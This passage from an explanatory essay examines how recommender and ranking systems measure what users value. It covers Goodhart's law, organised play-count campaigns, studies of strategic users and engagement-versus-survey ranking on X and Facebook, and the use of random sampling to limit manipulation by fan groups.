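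Fifty plays may also be a poor measure of intensity, since they could come from someone who can't stop listening or from someone who promised a fan club fifty plays. A satisfaction survey could help distinguish the two, but its result depends on whom the service asks. Suppose 95% of A's listeners say they enjoyed the song, compared with 60% of B's. A has the higher average, but B has more satisfied listeners, 12,000 to 950. If the service instead played both songs to strangers, perhaps 10% would enjoy A and 30% would enjoy B.

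A chart compiler would care most about the number of strangers, or about the 12,000. A recommender has to estimate whether the next listener is more like A's fans or B's, which requires neither total. If the listener is more like A's fans, A is the better choice, however few fans A has.

### Once the count matters

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. In a ranking, this happens because the count determines what other people see. If nobody published or used play counts, 50 plays would be fairly good evidence that a listener loved a song. Once fans know that plays raise a song's position, a fan who would have played it eight times may play it 50 times. The fan's affection is as real as before, but the 42 extra plays are evidence of a wish to help the singer.

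Organisers adapt their requests to what a service counts. If a service ranked the two songs by listeners, A's fan club could stop asking for repeat plays and ask each member to persuade 20 friends to play the song once. That would give A 21,000 listeners and first place. The new campaign would at least take more work, and some of the friends might like the song.

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) study how ranking systems should weight different user actions. They judge each action by how well it indicates that a user values the content, how hard it is for content producers to manipulate, and how accurately the system can predict it. In their model, users benefit when the system favours actions that are informative and predictable, while producers benefit when it favours actions that are informative and hard to manipulate. The researchers also calculated weights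 for Facebook using data on about 70 million shared links. The weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation, though that was not the researchers' aim.

Users also act strategically on their own behalf. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Nearly 60% said they deliberately shaped their feeds. One pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy, without necessarily enjoying them, to get away from darker material. Others hid real interests, such as religion or hiking, because they didn't want videos about them.

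In the researchers' mathematical model, this behaviour especially harms people with minority tastes. Someone who likes both folk music and current hits may avoid the hits for fear that the system will stop recommending folk. The listener misses songs they would have enjoyed, and the hits look less popular with folk listeners than they are. Haupt and colleagues suggest telling users that the system will ignore what they do with universally liked content, which would remove the reason to avoid it.

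Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategic behaviour directly. They built a music player and analysed the actions of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so only the instructions differed. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4.

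The researchers had also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But those who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which nobody had mentioned, so this is unlikely to fully explain their behaviour. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms.

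*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users don't behave strategically and that those who do often want to help a favourite creator. This was an untested expectation, and the later experiment counts against it. However, Cen's team told participants what the algorithm would track, while real users have to guess, so the effect in everyday listening may be smaller.

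Strategic behaviour can also improve recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos they would enjoy, because the platform would otherwise misjudge their overall taste. This leaves both the user and the platform better off. Such behaviour isn't a problem for a recommender as long as users roughly understand how it works. But a chart compiler who uses the same clicks to measure popularity will slightly underestimate comedy, even though no users have coordinated.

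### Engagement compared with what users say they want

A platform could also ask people what they want, since their actions are mixed evidence of it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

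The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

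Participants only slightly preferred the tweets the engagement algorithm chose, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference led to different conclusions about political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Ranking by what people say they want suits a system meant to predict enjoyment, but it may not suit one meant to show what deserves attention.

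The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had already selected half of them. A platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. Participants had no reason to answer strategically, because their answers had no effect on anyone's feed. If Twitter had asked every user the same question and ranked by the answers, campaigners would have told their supporters to say yes.

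*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why engagement and stated wishes diverge. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each person. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the person's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

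Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly. People often reply to argue, and X's 2023 ranking weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The evidence for this step is thin, since the team recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement.

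If the explanation is right, organised opponents who flood a post with angry replies may help it reach more people, and a promoter could provoke them deliberately. X has since cut the weight its ranking gives to replies, which should reduce the effect.

### Ranking for social effects

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month trial described earlier, researchers changed the target to promote posts with qualities they thought would improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. They did not base this change on engagement or users' wishes. This is a version of the third purpose, with researchers deciding what deserves attention.

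Adding news from 95 selected sources reduced dislike between the parties by 0.044 SD, but it also lowered participants' ratings of their experience by 0.068 SD. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced dislike by almost as much, 0.042 SD, without a statistically significant drop in those ratings. Across all five feeds, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

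Organised likes could not raise a post's score in these feeds, but they could still get it into the pool of 30 to 50 posts that each platform selected and the browser extension then worked from. Publishers would also have a strong reason to lobby for a place on the list of approved news sources.

### How platforms use satisfaction surveys

Many platforms already rank content using both engagement and surveys about single posts or videos. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used such surveys. Because few users answer, engineers train a model on the responses to predict what everyone else would have said.

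Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers to improve video recommendations. Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the answers, only 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier method had classed as matching a viewer's interests did so. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it selects. In a test with over ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

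The wording of a survey question affects what a ranking system optimizes for. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large video platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for similar posts. Only the third significantly improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. A company that wants people to return would choose the third question, although "worth your time" sounds closer to what users want for themselves.

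When the platform ranked partly by predicted answers to the third question, visits per user rose by 0.03% over 14 days, and users reported and rejected less content. Other live tests had similar results. A survey model in *USM* (2024) reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), satisfaction and watch time improved over seven days.

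Tests this short can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change at YouTube that demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above its earlier level after three months. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the feeds of a group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Surveys also have weaknesses. Workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, it was often hard to get any answer except 4 or 5. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

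### Why random sampling helps

Random surveys, like X's requests for ratings from invited Community Notes contributors, prevent an organised group from choosing what it rates. Buttons such as "see less like this" don't prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few per cent of users click them on most platforms, that people often use them to affect what others see, and that some platforms cap the signals in response.

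Suppose a music service has a million users, of whom 1,000 belong to A's fan club. If the service invites everyone to vote, and every club member does but only 1% of other users do, the club casts about 9% of the votes. If the service instead plays the song to 1,000 users chosen at random and all of them answer, the sample will contain one club member on average. That person can change the result by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about three points.

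Bribery becomes expensive too, because a promoter would have to pay 50,000 users, almost none of whom would be asked a question, to place about 50 paid supporters in the sample. If 10% of the public would have approved of the song anyway, the bribes would raise its approval only to about 14.5%.

However, this protection depends on choosing listeners at random, rather than plays. All 50,000 of A's plays came from its fans, so a survey shown after random plays would reach only them. Suppose the campaign then gets the song recommended to 5,000 strangers, who play it once each. The fans still account for 91% of plays, but only 17% of listeners. Surveying each listener once would give a much better answer, but it would still over-represent listeners who had sought the song out. To learn what the public thinks, the service has to play the song to people who did not choose it.

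Existing surveys correct for only some sampling bias. Facebook samples viewing sessions, so someone who opens the app ten times a day is more likely to be surveyed than someone who opens it once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random positions in the feed, whether or not the viewer had skipped the video. This corrects for the missing feedback from people who dislike a video and move on, but the recommender still determined who saw the video.

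Organisers can influence who answers a survey, even though they can't choose who receives it. Suppose the service invites 50,000 random users, including about 50 fan club members, and only 2% of ordinary users respond. If the club has told all its members to answer any survey they get, they will make up about 5% of the responses. The low response rate makes the club about 50 times as influential, giving it the same share that 50,000 organised users would have if everyone answered.

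Platforms try to correct for differences in who responds. Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to groups that seldom respond, defined by age, region, activity and time on the platform. These adjustments would miss a fan club whose members resemble other users in all those respects. A music service could also weight by whether people had played the singer before, which would account for most fans but not for paid participants new to the singer. Reminders or small payments to everyone invited would do more, because they would bring in ordinary listeners.

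Organised likes can still raise a video's predicted satisfaction even if no organiser answers a survey, because Facebook's survey model uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and those depend partly on likes and watch time. Surveying people at random limits the damage over time, since the model would learn to give likes less weight if heavily liked videos kept disappointing the people surveyed. But one campaign for one song would hardly change that weight, and the song could benefit for weeks.

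Asking people directly about every song would avoid the predictions but require far too many answers. A service that added 10,000 songs a week would need ten million answers to survey 1,000 people about each. If it instead used plays to pick 100 candidates and surveyed people only about those, it would need 100,000. An organised group could still get its song onto the shortlist, perhaps displacing a better one, but the song would then need the approval of people the group had never contacted.

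A survey of the whole public is a poor guide to minority tastes. If 2% of a service's million users speak a minority language, a sample of 1,000 users will include about 20 speakers, too few to judge a song in that language. The service could survey the 20,000 speakers separately. But if a fan club's 1,000 members all belonged to that community, they would make up 5% of the people eligible for the survey, compared with 0.1% of all users. Narrowing a survey to the people a song is for therefore increases the share of responses that an organised group among them can supply.
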